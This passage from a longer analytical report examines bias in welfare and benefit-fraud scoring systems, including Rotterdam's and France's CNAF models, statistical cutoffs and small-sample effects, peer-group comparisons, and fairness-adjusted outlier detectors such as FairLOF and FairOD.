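The city of Rotterdam gave outsiders unusually good access to a model of this kind. From 2017 to 2021, the city used a model built with the consulting firm Accenture to score about 30,000 welfare recipients for signs that they had broken the rules. The model had 315 inputs and combined 500 small decision trees, each of which could apply up to nine tests to a person's data. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model and its code, as well as training data that the city had disclosed by accident.

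The model did not use ethnicity, but about 20 of its variables concerned language, including which of 265 languages a person spoke and whether they had passed the Dutch test that welfare recipients must take. Lighthouse Reports made two copies of the data, one in which everyone had poor Dutch and one in which everyone had good Dutch, and scored both. It counted people as flagged if they scored above the cutoff for the top 10% of original scores. The model flagged 2.2 times as many people in the copy with poor Dutch. On its own, not passing the language test raised the rate more than 1.5 times.

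Language is an imperfect proxy for ethnicity. Turkish and Dutch speakers were both under-represented among the high scores. People with the language code "0" were over-represented, and the city admitted that it didn't know what this code meant. An overall measure of association between language and migration background would blur these differences, which is a good reason to check individual values, as Sharma does.

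Other variables also contained information about language. Caseworkers often thought that people who had failed the language test would take longer to find work, and they wrote fewer comments about the attitude of people with poor Dutch. Both kinds of assessment were inputs to the model. Some records of appointments with the city also reflected whether a person had met the language requirement. If Rotterdam had deleted the 20 language variables, some information about language would have remained.

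The results for parents suggest that deleting a variable can leave much of a disparity in place. Parents' share of the high-risk group was almost 1.7 times their share of the data. When Lighthouse Reports changed the data to make everyone the parent of one child and left everything else the same, the share of people above the cutoff was only 1.09 times the normal level. Larger families may have had a larger effect, but much of the disparity came from variables correlated with parenthood, such as having been in a relationship.

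The model did include sex, and women scored about 0.01 higher than men on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. When Lighthouse Reports changed only the recorded sex, the gap grew to almost 0.02. Other variables must therefore have lowered women's scores relative to men's, so comparing the averages understated the effect of sex by about half.

These experiments have limits. Some of the altered profiles were implausible, such as a pensioner with a toddler. The training data were also unrepresentative, since about half the cases involved rule-breaking, compared with 21% in the city's random checks. Most importantly, Lighthouse Reports had no data on individual outcomes, so it couldn't test whether language predicted rule-breaking in its own right. It is therefore still unclear whether language was a proxy under the Federal Reserve definition.

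Rotterdam did not rely on that. It generally accepted the findings and said its own tests had led to similar conclusions. It agreed that the language variables were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background, but pointed out that some people born in the Netherlands also have poor literacy. The city had changed its selection of variables four times before it stopped using the model in 2021, and it concluded that no version could be entirely free of bias.

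Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025), in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, argue that the city could have foreseen the problem. They compare the list of indicators with the history of Dutch welfare policy, in which officials have long treated single and migrant mothers with suspicion, and find the same categories in both. Anyone can make this comparison without personal data, and it would have identified the language variables immediately. However, it can't show how large an effect is, and it doesn't always show the direction. For example, a reader of the list would probably not have guessed that Turkish speakers scored low.

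### The French family benefits score

CNAF, the national office of the French agency CAF, has used weighted scores since 2010. In *How We Investigated France's Mass Profiling Machine*, Lighthouse Reports describes its analysis with *Le Monde* of the version used from 2014 to 2020. This version had 33 variables, and each possible value had a weight between −0.81 and +0.89. A formula converted the total into a score from 0 to 1. Most households that CNAF flagged scored at least 0.6.

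Receiving disability benefits, being young and being divorced all raised the score. A family with a stable income had an average score of 0.33, while a person who worked and received disability benefits had 0.66. These are averages over hypothetical combinations of the other variables, because the journalists didn't know how often each combination occurred in real households. They also had no data on ethnicity, so they couldn't test for it.

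CNAF replied that the variables had a statistical basis and that it used them "without discriminatory intent". It described the score as a way to sort files by complexity. Its director, Nicolas Grivel, confirmed that CNAF had never audited any of its models for bias. Intent is irrelevant to whether the variables are proxies, because none of the three definitions requires it.

CAF did look for proxies in the version it introduced in 2026. It kept a sensitive variable only if the benefit rules could explain its link to overpayments. It dropped sex and address because no rule would explain why they mattered. It kept the ages of children because some benefits stop at a certain age and older children may start to earn money that parents forget to declare. It dropped nationality, even though the rules do differ for foreigners, because it considered the variable too sensitive. It also excluded past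 checks and data on how people contacted the agency. Like the Federal Reserve definition, this approach accepts a variable that matters in its own right, but it requires a plausible mechanism as well as a correlation.

The effect on single parents was small. According to CNAF's *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d'un groupe de travail du comité d'éthique* (2025), the minutes of a meeting with its ethics committee, they made up 43% of the top 5% of scores under the previous version. Under the new version, they make up 43% for the period before France began pre-filling income declarations and 40% for the period after. The minutes imply that they are about 16% of all households. These figures can't isolate the effect of deletion, because the full list of variables in the previous version isn't public and other things changed at the same time. Checks also found large, long-running overpayments in 31%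 of single parents' files, compared with 18% overall, so a score that predicts such overpayments at all will rank single parents higher on average.

For the variable describing a couple's work situation, CNAF puts 98% of single parents in a broad category called "other situations", which has an odds multiplier of 1. Couples who both work get 0.8, so a single parent in that category has 1.25 times the odds of a two-earner couple whose file is otherwise identical. CNAF maintains that the variable does not discriminate directly against single parents because it gives them no extra risk, but this is true only relative to the reference point of 1. For the period before pre-filling, the possibility of maintenance payments, which mainly concerns separated parents, multiplies the odds by 1.9.

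Another variable in that part of the model is the *complément familial*, a means-tested supplement for families with at least three children. It raises the odds by 1.4 to 1.9 times, depending on the amount. A family that receives it is certain to be large, so it is a perfect proxy for family size under the correlation definition. But it is also obviously linked to overpayments, because a mistake about income directly changes what the family should get, so it is very likely not a proxy under the Federal Reserve's definition.

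The two sides in the French court case disagree about this kind of variable. CNAF argues that its criteria are indispensable for calculating benefits. In La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026), a court filing on behalf of 15 organisations, the claimants answer that an agency may need to know a family's size to pay it correctly without needing it to decide whom to inspect. They have a point, since using family size to calculate benefits treats nobody worse, while using it to select people for inspection might. But errors occur in the information used for the calculation, so a score that excluded all of it would find far fewer of them. A definition of a proxy can't settle how much inequality to accept for greater accuracy, which is what the two sides disagree about.

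The filing also describes an internal CNAF study of all claimants in 2024. La Quadrature du Net reports that single mothers, couples with at least one foreign partner, and households that include someone from outside the EU were over-represented in the top 5% of scores in both the old and new versions. If so, the score contains information about sex and nationality, though it uses neither as a variable. CNAF disputes that the study is reliable or significant, and the filing doesn't give the size of the differences. Members of the ethics committee have asked CNAF to examine nationality and disability as it examined single parenthood. The code has been public since January 2026, so outsiders can calculate how much each variable contributes to a household's score. But only CNAF has the nationality data needed to find out which variables are responsible for the over-representation by nationality.

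## How cutoffs enlarge small differences and flag small entities by chance

La Quadrature du Net's finding about French families concerns the top 5% of scores. The choice of 5% matters because two groups can have very similar scores overall and still differ sharply in how often they receive the highest scores, which are the only ones that lead to a flag.

### Why the ratio grows as the cutoff rises

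Suppose the scores in two groups follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with the same spread, but group B's average is 0.3 standard deviations higher. A standard deviation measures how far scores typically lie from their average, so this gap is small. A random member of group B would outscore a random member of the other group 58% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no gap. In a second case, the averages are equal, but the standard deviation of group B's scores is 1.2 times as large.

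| Cutoff (standard deviations above group A's average) | Group A flag rate | Group B, higher average | Ratio to A | Group B, wider spread | Ratio to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 24.2% | 1.5 | 20.2% | 1.3 |
| 2 | 2.28% | 4.46% | 2.0 | 4.78% | 2.1 |
| 3 | 0.135% | 0.347% | 2.6 | 0.621% | 4.6 |

The ratios grow because a bell curve thins out faster and faster. Raising the cutoff from 2 to 3 removes 94% of group A's flags but only 92% of the flags in a group B with the higher average. If the groups are equal in size, the number of people in group B for each person in group A at a score of x is:

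higher average: e^(0.3x − 0.045)

wider spread: (1 ÷ 1.2) × e^(0.153x²)

The first expression depends on x and the second on the square of x. A difference in spread therefore matters little near the average, but farther from the average it matters more than the difference in averages.

As the cutoff rises, the ratio gets worse but the gap in percentage points shrinks. With the higher average, the gap falls from 8.3 points at a cutoff of 1 to 0.2 points at a cutoff of 3, so the disparity affects fewer people.

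When the cutoff depends on how many cases inspectors can handle, as at CAF, losing staff may increase the ratio even if the scoring rule stays the same. DUO's points table also shows a higher ratio at a stricter cutoff. For students with a non-European background, the ratio was about 2.0 in the top two risk bands together and about 2.7 in the top band alone.

The exact ratios hold only for a bell curve, which real scores may not follow. In an exponential distribution, which thins out at a constant rate, a gap of 0.3 standard deviations produces a ratio of 1.35 at every cutoff above the lowest scores. An agency should therefore count the flags at its own cutoff instead of inferring the ratio from a formula.

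### Equal averages can hide unequal flagging

An auditor who compared only average scores would miss the disparity in the second case, because group B's extra very high and very low scores cancel out. The correlation between group membership and the score is also zero. The auditor would find the disparity only by comparing the spread of the scores or the share of each group above the cutoff.

Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2020) study this problem in hiring and college admissions in *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance*. In their model, true quality has the same average and spread in both groups, but the employer's estimates contain more random error for one group. If the employer selects the candidates with the highest estimates, and fewer than half are selected, the group with the larger errors is over-represented. This can happen without anyone being biased, and Emelianov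 and colleagues note that decision makers are often unaware that the estimates vary more for one group.

The model implies that an agency scoring people for fraud can over-flag a group that is no riskier than any other if it measures that group's risk less accurately. The extra flags are also less likely to be right. In the simplest version of the model, equalising the flag rates would improve the selection, but that requires separate cutoffs for each group. The effect can reverse when a scoring model learns its weights from data. If it has little useful information about a group, a well-fitted scoring model gives most members scores close to the group's average, which narrows the spread.

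### Why small providers stand out

Agencies often score firms or clinics on a rate, such as the share of claims that contain an error. Small providers' rates vary more by chance than large providers' rates because they are calculated from fewer claims. Suppose every provider has a true error rate of 10%, and the agency flags any provider whose sample shows 20% or more. With a sample of 20 claims, the agency will flag a small provider if it finds at least four errors, which happens by chance in about 13% of such samples. With a sample of 200, a large provider must have at least 40 errors to be flagged, which happens in fewer than 1 sample in 10,000. If there are 500 small providers and 500 large ones, the agency will flag about 67 small ones and probably no large ones, though all 1,000 have the same true error rate.

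This is unfair to small providers, but it has a disparate impact on a protected group only if the group is concentrated among them. Suppose members of group B own 200 of the 1,000 providers, and 160 of those are small, compared with 340 of the other 800. The agency will flag about 10.6% of group B's providers and 5.7% of the rest, a ratio of 1.9. A similar problem arises if small clinics, whoever owns them, mainly serve a protected group, because patients may have to look for care elsewhere when the agency suspends a clinic's payments.

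There is some evidence that protected groups are concentrated in small entities. England's care regulator, the CQC, found that general practices led by ethnic minority doctors are more likely to have only one GP partner. But there is little evidence that these practices are flagged more often as a result. The CQC looked into concerns that they received worse inspection outcomes, but its *Ethnic minority-led GP practices* (2023) reports that the data were too limited to find a relationship between leaders' ethnicity and ratings. Those ratings come from inspections rather than a statistical cutoff, so better data would still have tested only indirectly whether cutoffs flag small practices more often.

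### Limits that widen for small samples

The agency can avoid most of these false alarms by requiring stronger evidence from smaller samples. A *funnel plot* is a chart that shows each provider's rate against its number of cases, with limits on either side of the average:

limits = p ± z × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

The limits depend on the average rate (p), the provider's number of cases (n) and how strict the limits are set to be (z). Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues (2023) report in *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance* that, in health care, a provider outside the 95% limits (z = 1.96) usually triggers an alert and one outside the 99.8% limits (z = 3.09) an alarm. If the average rate is 10%, the upper 95% limit is 23.1% for a provider with 20 cases and 14.2% for one with 200. A rate of 20% is therefore within the limit for the small provider but well above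 it for the large one.

The formula is only approximate for small counts, because errors come in whole numbers. A provider with 20 cases crosses the upper 95% limit when it has five errors. Among such providers with a true error rate of 10%, 4.3% cross the limit by chance, rather than the 2.5% expected under the formula. Seaton and Manktelow (2012), in *The probability of being identified as an outlier*, found similar discrepancies in the limits that hospitals use for death rates. Exact probabilities are easy to calculate, so agencies have little excuse for relying on the approximation.

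A more serious problem is that honest providers do not all have the same true rate. Some have harder cases, and an agency that relies on the formula will attribute these differences to misconduct or luck. The standard correction multiplies p(1 − p) by a factor φ, which statisticians estimate from how much the providers actually vary. If φ is 4, the limits are twice as far from the average. But widespread fraud also increases the variation between providers, so the correction can hide the fraud the agency is looking for.

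The choice of method matters most for borderline cases. Pavlou and colleagues applied three methods, each allowing for some real variation, to death rates in 41 heart surgery hospitals. Three hospitals were outliers under at least one method, but only one was an outlier under all three.

Some agencies don't adjust for sample size. Medicare contractors send doctors reports that compare their billing with that of their peers. According to Optometric Management, a trade magazine, "significantly higher" in these reports meant in 2016 that the difference was statistically significant. In a 2021 sample published by the American Academy of Ophthalmology, it meant at or above the 90th percentile. The report leaves out doctors with too little data, but a doctor who just meets the minimum is more likely to land in the top tenth by chance than one with thousands of claims. The reports also compare several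 kinds of billing, and each adds a chance of a false alarm. With five independent measures and a 4.3% risk on each, about 20% of honest providers would exceed at least one limit.

### Shrinking a rate towards the average

The second remedy adjusts the rate itself. *Shrinkage* replaces a provider's rate with a weighted average of that rate and the rate for all providers:

shrunken rate = w × own rate + (1 − w) × average rate

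w = τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²), where σ² = p(1 − p) ÷ n

τ² is the variance of the true rates between providers, and σ² is the variance due to chance. If true rates typically differ from the 10% average by about 5 percentage points, τ² is 0.0025. A provider with 20 cases then gets a weight of 0.36, so an observed rate of 20% shrinks to 13.6%. With 200 cases, the weight is 0.85 and the rate shrinks only to 18.5%.

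Shrinkage can improve predictions as well as help small providers. *Development and validation of risk-adjusted quality indicators for the long-term outcome*, a study of sepsis care in German hospitals, cites earlier work showing that shrunken rates predict future performance better than unadjusted ones. An extreme rate in a small sample usually reflects some luck, which is unlikely to repeat.

Both remedies make real misconduct by small providers harder to detect. The table compares the chance of a flag for providers with the average true error rate of 10% and for those with a true error rate of 20%.

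| Rule | 20 cases, true rate 10% | 20 cases, true rate 20% | 200 cases, true rate 10% | 200 cases, true rate 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cutoff of 20% | 13% | 59% | under 0.01% | 53% |
| Upper 95% limit | 4.3% | 37% | 2.7% | 98% |
| Upper 99.8% limit | 0.2% | 9% | 0.2% | 88% |

With the strictest limit, a small provider that makes errors at twice the average rate has a 91% chance of not being flagged. Shrinkage has much the same effect. If the agency flags shrunken rates of 15% or more, a provider with 20 cases again needs five errors to be flagged. But the fixed cutoff also misses nearly half of the large providers with a true rate of 20%, which account for far more wrong payments. The 95% limit catches almost all of them.

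Studies of hospitals report the same drawback. *Observed to expected or logistic regression to identify hospitals* simulated Norwegian death rates and found that every method was likely to miss small hospitals with truly unusual results, even with three years of data. *A Combined Measure of Procedural Volume and Outcome to Assess Hospital Quality* found that shrinkage made every Dutch hospital that performed colorectal cancer surgery look average, so it identified no poor performers.

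An investigator can collect more cases, which a hospital statistician often can't do. If a clinic has four errors in 20 claims, the agency can check another 100 claims before it treats the clinic as high risk. The extra check takes staff time and burdens the clinic somewhat, but much less than a suspension would. It isn't possible for a provider that has only ever submitted 20 claims.

### Who counts as comparable

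Funnel plots and shrinkage both need an average, and the result can depend on which group's average is used. In a sample Medicare report published by AAPM&R, a US association of rehabilitation physicians, a doctor's figure of 1.9 for one billing code is significantly "higher" than the 1.7 for the same specialty but "within the norm" compared with 1.8 for the whole country. *From Prediction to Explainable Provider Behavior Profiles for Fraud, Waste, and Abuse* (2026) warns that a poorly chosen peer group can make it hard to tell unusual behaviour from specialisation, patient mix or geography. It recommends keeping a provider's difference from its peers separate from changes in its own billing over time.

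France's public health insurer picks out GPs who prescribe unusually many days of sick leave per patient of working age, then sets them a reduction target or requires prior approval for their sick notes. After complaints from doctors, it recently redrew the groups it uses to compare GPs. Le Quotidien du Médecin reports that in an earlier campaign the insurer selected GPs who prescribed at least twice as much sick leave per patient as comparable colleagues. It ignored total volume to avoid penalising doctors with many patients.

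That campaign also adjusted for patients' characteristics, but doctors' unions objected to the method. They cited a GP who had many chronically ill and low-income patients and had prescribed about 7,000 days of leave, compared with a regional average of about 2,200. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin, the insurer converted the GP's 7,000 days into 11,000 by comparing the GP with an average doctor who had a standardised set of patients.

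For its 2025 campaign, the insurer compared GPs in the same region whose neighbourhoods had similar levels of deprivation and similar access to doctors. Assurance Maladie's *Cycle de travail arrêts de travail* (2026), a set of slides for a working group, explains that the insurer then calculated how many days of sick leave each GP would have prescribed if they had followed the habits of those colleagues. The calculation accounts for patients' age, sex, long-term illness and means-tested health cover. The insurer compares the GP's actual figure with this expected one, so a doctor with many sick patients no longer has to match a doctor with few.

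Adjustments like these always leave something out. According to an amendment in the Assemblée nationale, the system penalises doctors acting in good faith whose patients have physically demanding jobs or psychiatric illnesses. The new method accounts for these factors only in part, through neighbourhood statistics and the long-term illness category. If that isn't enough, doctors who treat many people with a mental disability will face more checks, and their patients may find it harder to get sick leave.

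The insurer selected 996 GPs and dropped 263 of the cases after hearing from the doctors. Small practices don't seem to be the main problem, since the selected GPs had about as many patients as the national average of 482. But 482 patients provide less information than one might expect, because a few long absences can dominate the total. Ten extra patients who are off work for a whole six-month period add nearly four days per patient, compared with an average of about five days for GPs who were not selected.

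Chance may also explain some of the campaign's apparent success. Among the first GPs selected, sick leave per patient fell by 28% in a year, while it rose by 8.5% among those not selected. Doctors selected when their rates were unusually high would tend to fall back towards the average even without a campaign. After the 2023 campaign, sick leave also fell among doctors whose cases the insurer had dropped. This fits the explanation, although the first letter may have made those doctors more cautious.

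Assurance Maladie reports that men made up 59.6% of the GPs selected and 51.8% of all GPs, so the insurer selected male GPs about 1.4 times as often as female ones. The selected GPs were also older on average. The slides don't separate the effects of age and sex, and they contain nothing on ethnicity.

The US food assistance programme, SNAP, uses a looser comparison to look for shops that illegally exchange benefits for cash. In *Wahby v. United States* (2025), a federal court in Rhode Island upheld a permanent ban on a small convenience store that a system named ALERT had flagged. Officials compared the store with convenience stores of similar size in the same county. The owner said the shop served a poor community with few alternatives within walking distance, but the court pointed to 108 other authorised stores within two miles.

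The ruling's comparison of transaction sizes is weaker than it sounds. The shop's "large" transactions averaged 399% more than a typical transaction at comparable stores, but officials had picked them out for being large. According to the ruling, the shop also had 173% more transactions and 180% more revenue from benefits than comparable stores, which implies that its average purchase was only about 3% bigger. Other evidence did not depend on the comparison group. For example, the shop submitted receipts for 67 containers of infant formula in a period when it had bought only 30.

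Corner stores make up 45% of the retailers in the programme but over 90% of fraud cases, according to Rubin (2018), which makes them at least 11 times as likely as other retailers to face a fraud case. Small samples can't explain much of this, given that the Rhode Island shop had 5,559 transactions in six months. Corner stores may commit more fraud, or their ordinary business may resemble it. The Intercept's *How an Algorithm Kicks Small Businesses Out of the Food Stamps Program* (2018) describes a Dominican-born grocer in New York who let regular customers buy on credit and repay him when their benefits arrived. The rules prohibit credit, but ALERT was meant to detect benefits being exchanged for cash, and the large repayments looked the same in the data. He permanently lost the right to accept benefits. The Intercept gives no figures on the ethnicity of disqualified owners, so his case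 shows how a neighbourhood custom can trigger a flag but not whether immigrant owners are banned more often.

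## Why outlier detectors over-flag small and unusual groups

The New York grocer's shop stood out on a single measure, the size of his customers' repayments. An outlier detector combines many variables, so a household can also stand out through an unusual combination of ordinary values. The detector isn't trained on confirmed cases of wrongdoing, so its designers have to define "unusual" themselves. Three common detectors (local outlier factor, isolation forest and the autoencoder) use different definitions, and they can treat the same minority in opposite ways.

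### Local outlier factor: how crowded the data are nearby

Local outlier factor compares how crowded the data are around an entity with how crowded they are around the entities most like it. Ding, Xi and Akoglu (2024), in *Outlier Detection Bias Busted*, set out the calculation:

1. Choose a number k and find the entity's k nearest neighbours, meaning the k entities with the most similar records.
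2. Measure the distance from the entity to each neighbour. If the neighbour's own kth-nearest neighbour is further away than that, use the longer distance.
3. Average these distances and divide 1 by the average. The result is the density around the entity.
4. Divide the average density around the neighbours by the density around the entity.

A score near 1 means an entity's surroundings are about as crowded as its neighbours'. A score well above 1 means the entity is more isolated than they are.

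Suppose a few families share an unusual way of living, such as three generations in one home. They resemble one another, but there are fewer than k of them, so each family's nearest neighbours must include ordinary households some distance away. For a cluster like this, the derivation by Ding and colleagues reduces to:

score ≈ m/k + (1 − m/k) × (gap ÷ spacing)

Here m is the number of families in the cluster, the gap is their distance from ordinary households, and the spacing is the typical distance between those ordinary households. If k is 40 and the gap is five times the spacing, a cluster of 10 families scores 4.0 and a cluster of 30 scores 2.0. If the cluster has more than 40 families, each family's 40 nearest neighbours are all in the cluster, and the score drops to 1. The score does not depend on whether the families have done anything wrong, so fifty fraudsters who submit near-identical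 claims would go unflagged just as fifty honest families would, an effect statisticians call *masking*.

The detector is less likely to flag members of a thinly spread group because it compares them with neighbours who are also thinly spread. If the spacing between members is as large as the gap between the group and everyone else, the score is 1 regardless of the group's size.

### Isolation forest: how few cuts separate an entity

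An isolation forest, the method behind Denmark's "Really Single" model, picks a variable at random and cuts the data at a random point between the variable's lowest and highest values. It then cuts each part again in the same way until every entity is alone. It repeats the whole process many times, typically building 100 trees of cuts from samples of 256 entities, and calculates:

score = 2^(−h ÷ c)

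Here, h is the average number of cuts needed to isolate the entity, and c is the typical number for a sample of a given size, about 10.2 for 256 entities. In a sample of 256, an entity that averages 10.2 cuts scores 0.5, and one that averages three scores 0.82.

Spread affects an isolation forest's score because a random cut is more likely to fall in a wide gap than in a narrow one. If household size runs from 1 to 11 people, a cut on that variable has a 10% chance of separating a household of two from a household of three, but a 30% chance of separating a household of eight from one of eleven. Members of a thinly spread group therefore tend to be isolated after fewer cuts. Unlike local outlier factor, the isolation forest does not adjust for how spread out their neighbours are.

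Group size also affects the score. A group that makes up 1% of recipients has two or three members in a sample of 256, while one that makes up 20% has about 51. If a single cut separates the whole group from everyone else, isolating one member takes roughly 1.7 more cuts when the group has three members in the sample and 7 more when it has 51. Members of the smaller group then score about 0.83 and members of the larger group about 0.58, even though both groups are equally distinct from the rest of the population.

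### Autoencoder: how badly a compressed copy fits

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses each record into a few numbers and then reconstructs an approximate copy from them. The score is the reconstruction error, which is the sum of the squared differences between the original and the copy. Training minimizes the total error over all entities, and learning patterns that many entities share reduces that total the most.

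An extreme case shows how group size affects the result. Suppose the records contain one variable, which is 0 for everyone in group A and 10 for everyone in group B, and the model compresses the data so severely that it must reproduce every value as the same number. The average gives the smallest total squared error.

| Group B's share of the data | Number the model settles on | Error for each member of A | Error for each member of B |
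|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 25 | 25 |
| 20% | 2 | 4 | 64 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 90.25 |

B's members look more abnormal as their share falls, even though neither group's records have changed. The effect is weaker in a real autoencoder, which can store several patterns, but a small group still contributes little to the total error that the network is trained to reduce. A varied group is at a further disadvantage because many different patterns are harder to compress than one.

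### Simulations with a shrinking minority

Shekhar and colleagues simulated two groups of equal size and then increased the ratio of majority to minority members. As the minority's share fell, its outlier scores rose, and so did its flag rate relative to the majority's.

Another of their simulated datasets had 2,000 people in the majority and 400 in the minority, with wrongdoing equally common in both. One variable was related to wrongdoing and the other only to group membership. An ordinary autoencoder that was not given group membership flagged 2.6% of the majority and 12.8% of the minority.

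Ding and colleagues tried to find out which features of the data cause this. They simulated 1,000 people in each of two groups, with a base rate of 5% or 10% in both. Each person had 15 variables, of which five reflected wrongdoing, five were proxies for group membership, and five were unrelated to either. In one version the wrongdoers resembled each other, as they might if they colluded, and in another each deviated in their own way. The researchers then altered group B's data in one of four ways, at increasing strength:

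- They deleted up to 80% of the group at random, as if an agency had collected too little data on it.
- They deleted up to 80% of the group's wrongdoers but nobody else, as if these people were better at staying out of the data.
- They made the group's measurements noisier or, in a separate test, systematically too high.
- They disguised up to 40% of the group as members of group A on some of the proxy variables, as if people were hiding their origins. This broke the group into small fragments.

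Their standard for a fair detector is that flags depend only on the variables that bear on wrongdoing:

P(flag | wrongdoing variables, proxies, irrelevant variables) = P(flag | wrongdoing variables)

Two people who have the same values for the variables that reflect wrongdoing must have the same chance of being flagged, whatever their postcode or family name. This standard does not require equal flag rates, because one group may have more people with suspicious values. It also rules out flagging someone for an irrelevant oddity, even if this harms no protected group. The standard is difficult to apply because somebody has to decide which variables reflect wrongdoing. For example, household composition helps to show whether a benefit recipient is really single, but it also tracks ethnicity, so it does not fit neatly into any of the three categories.

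The detectors reacted differently to the same changes:

| Change to group B | Local outlier factor | Isolation forest | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer members | Flags B less | Flags B much more | Flags B more |
| Fewer wrongdoers | Flags B above its base rate | Flags B above its base rate | Flags B above its base rate |
| Noisier measurements, dissimilar wrongdoers | More false flags in B | More false flags in B | More false flags in B |
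| Split into fragments, similar wrongdoers | Many more false flags in B | Slightly more false flags in B | More false flags in B |

When group B shrank, its members were more thinly spread. The isolation forest separated them in few cuts, while local outlier factor compared them with each other and rated few as outliers. Local outlier factor also missed some of B's real wrongdoers, who were hard to distinguish from their scattered neighbours, and put more false flags on group A. When group B broke into fragments, local outlier factor did worst. Beyond a certain point it flagged nobody in group A, because it treated every small fragment as a suspicious cluster. The isolation forest did better because it cuts on one variable at a time and could still find wrongdoers by cutting on the right variables.

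Two of the changes did surprisingly little harm. Noisier measurements hardly mattered if the wrongdoers resembled each other, because the wrongdoers still formed a distinct cluster. Systematically inflating group B's values on the wrongdoing variables had no effect on any detector, because the two groups were so far apart on the proxy variables that the detectors in effect compared members of group B only with each other. Real groups overlap, so an inflated value might make someone more likely to be flagged.

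Ding and colleagues conclude from these results that biased data are only part of the problem and that unfairness arises when a detector's assumptions do not suit the data. The best evidence is the experiment with the shrinking group, in which two detectors made opposite errors on the same data. They also point out that each change they made by hand can occur naturally. Groups differ in size, variety and base rate even if the agency measures everyone perfectly, and a label such as "Asian" or "Hispanic" covers many distinct populations. In 2011, Google, Facebook and other companies tried to block users with uncommon names because they assumed such names were fake. The researchers note that this could discriminate against people with African first names, which vary a great deal.

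The choice of settings probably made the detectors look better than they would in practice. The researchers chose the settings that found the most wrongdoers, which an agency without confirmed cases cannot do. With 200 wrongdoers in two similar clusters of 100, for example, the best k for local outlier factor was around 240. An agency that guessed 20 would have missed both clusters. The simulation is also far from real life, with bell-shaped data, well-separated groups and only one alteration at a time. It shows how each detector can fail, but not how often detectors fail in actual use.

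### FairLOF: adjusting the distances

Padmanabhan and Abraham (2021), in *FairLOF*, try to repair local outlier factor directly, starting from a case in which it over-flags the smaller group. Suppose a dataset is 75% male, and the distance measure tends to place people of the same sex closer together. A typical man has mostly men nearby. A woman's nearest neighbours are also mostly men, but they are further from her, so she looks more isolated than an equally unusual man.

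This seems to contradict the simulation in which local outlier factor flagged the shrinking group less. The results probably differ because of where the group is located in the data. The simulated group B was far from group A and still had about 200 members at its smallest, so its members had one another as neighbours, unlike members of a minority scattered thinly among the majority.

FairLOF shortens the distances for people whose neighbours mostly belong to other groups:

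corrected distance = distance × (1 − λ × W × D × V)

V is the share of the person's neighbours who belong to other groups, and D is the share of the whole dataset that belongs to the person's own group. W grows with the gap between the largest group's share of the dataset and its share of the original flags. The user sets λ, the overall strength. (If the original detector over-flags the largest group instead, the minus sign becomes a plus.)

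With λ at 0.5 and W at 1.1, a woman in the example whose neighbours are 80% men has her distances cut by 11%. For someone in a group that makes up 1% of the data, with no neighbours from the same group, the cut is only about half a per cent. Padmanabhan and Abraham included D to avoid overcorrecting for very small groups, but it also means that the people with the fewest similar neighbours get almost no correction.

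The method was tested on five datasets, including census records, credit card clients and tweets, with up to 500 flags in each. On one of two measures, replacing about 5% of the flagged entities reduced the difference in make-up between the flagged set and the whole dataset by 16% to 54%. The replacements had nearly the same outlier scores as the entities they displaced. However, the datasets had no labels for true outliers, so the experiment measured only agreement with the original detector, which may have been poor at finding wrongdoers.

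A simpler repair is a quota, where the agency ranks each group separately and flags the same share from the top of each list. Padmanabhan and Abraham accept this for a single characteristic but consider it unworkable for several. More than 200 nationalities and at least 10 ethnicities make over 2,000 combinations, while an agency may be able to check only a few hundred people. Most combinations could then never get a flag, however unusual their members' records.

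FairLOF and quotas both use group membership to decide who gets a flag. Shekhar and colleagues object that this is disparate treatment, which is unlawful in some settings. An agency that doesn't record ethnicity can't apply either method to ethnic groups.

### FairOD: penalising the detector during training

The alternative that Shekhar and colleagues propose, FairOD, uses group membership only during training. It is an autoencoder that minimises a combination of three quantities:

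loss = α × reconstruction error + (1 − α) × |correlation between score and group| + γ × ranking loss

Without the ranking loss, the detector could equalise flag rates by flagging suspicious people in one group and more or less random people in the other, which the paper calls "laziness". The ranking loss penalises the detector for departing from an ordinary autoencoder's ranking of people within each group, especially near the top. This assumes that ranking is sound.

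The researchers tested FairOD on six datasets, each with four or five majority members for every minority member and a base rate of 5% in both groups. These are the flag rates in four of them:

| Dataset and minority group | Ordinary autoencoder: majority | Ordinary autoencoder: minority | FairOD: majority | FairOD: minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated people | 2.6% | 12.8% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
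| Census records, women | 3.6% | 4.3% | 5.0% | 5.1% |
| Tweets, African-American dialect | 3.7% | 10.2% | 4.9% | 5.3% |
| Credit card clients aged 25 or under | 4.5% | 6.4% | 4.7% | 6.6% |

FairOD closed most of the gap in three of these datasets but left it almost unchanged among credit card clients. One possible reason is that its loss penalises only the correlation between score and group, which can be zero even when one group has a larger share of its members above the cutoff.

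FairOD was about as accurate as the ordinary autoencoder, but on some datasets neither was very accurate. On the tweets, where the target was abusive language, FairOD ranked an abusive tweet above an inoffensive one only 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Equal flag rates for two dialects have limited value if most of the flags are wrong. The real datasets also used stand-ins for wrongdoing. In the census data, for instance, the "outliers" were people who earned more than $50,000 a year.

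Ding and colleagues included FairOD in their experiment. It performed well when a group shrank, the problem it was built for, but worse when group B broke into fragments. In that case, flag rates stayed fairly balanced, but more of the flags in group B were wrong. When group B had fewer wrongdoers, FairOD flagged it above its base rate, as the other detectors did. This is to be expected because FairOD pushes the groups' flag rates together.

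### Why equal flag rates still distort the flagged set

An agency may use its flagged cases to estimate how common wrongdoing is in each group or to train its next model. Shekhar and colleagues prove that if a detector is better than random selection and flags all groups at the same rate, the flagged set must overstate the base rate of at least one group.

Let w be a group's share of the population, b its base rate and p the precision of its flags. Because flag rates are equal, each group has the same share of the flagged set as of the population. The detector's overall precision is therefore w_A p_A + w_B p_B, and the overall base rate is w_A b_A + w_B b_B. Being better than random means that the first sum is larger than the second:

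w_A (p_A − b_A) + w_B (p_B − b_B) > 0

Both shares are positive, so at least one of the brackets must be positive too. In a group whose bracket is positive, wrongdoing is more common among flagged people than in the group as a whole.

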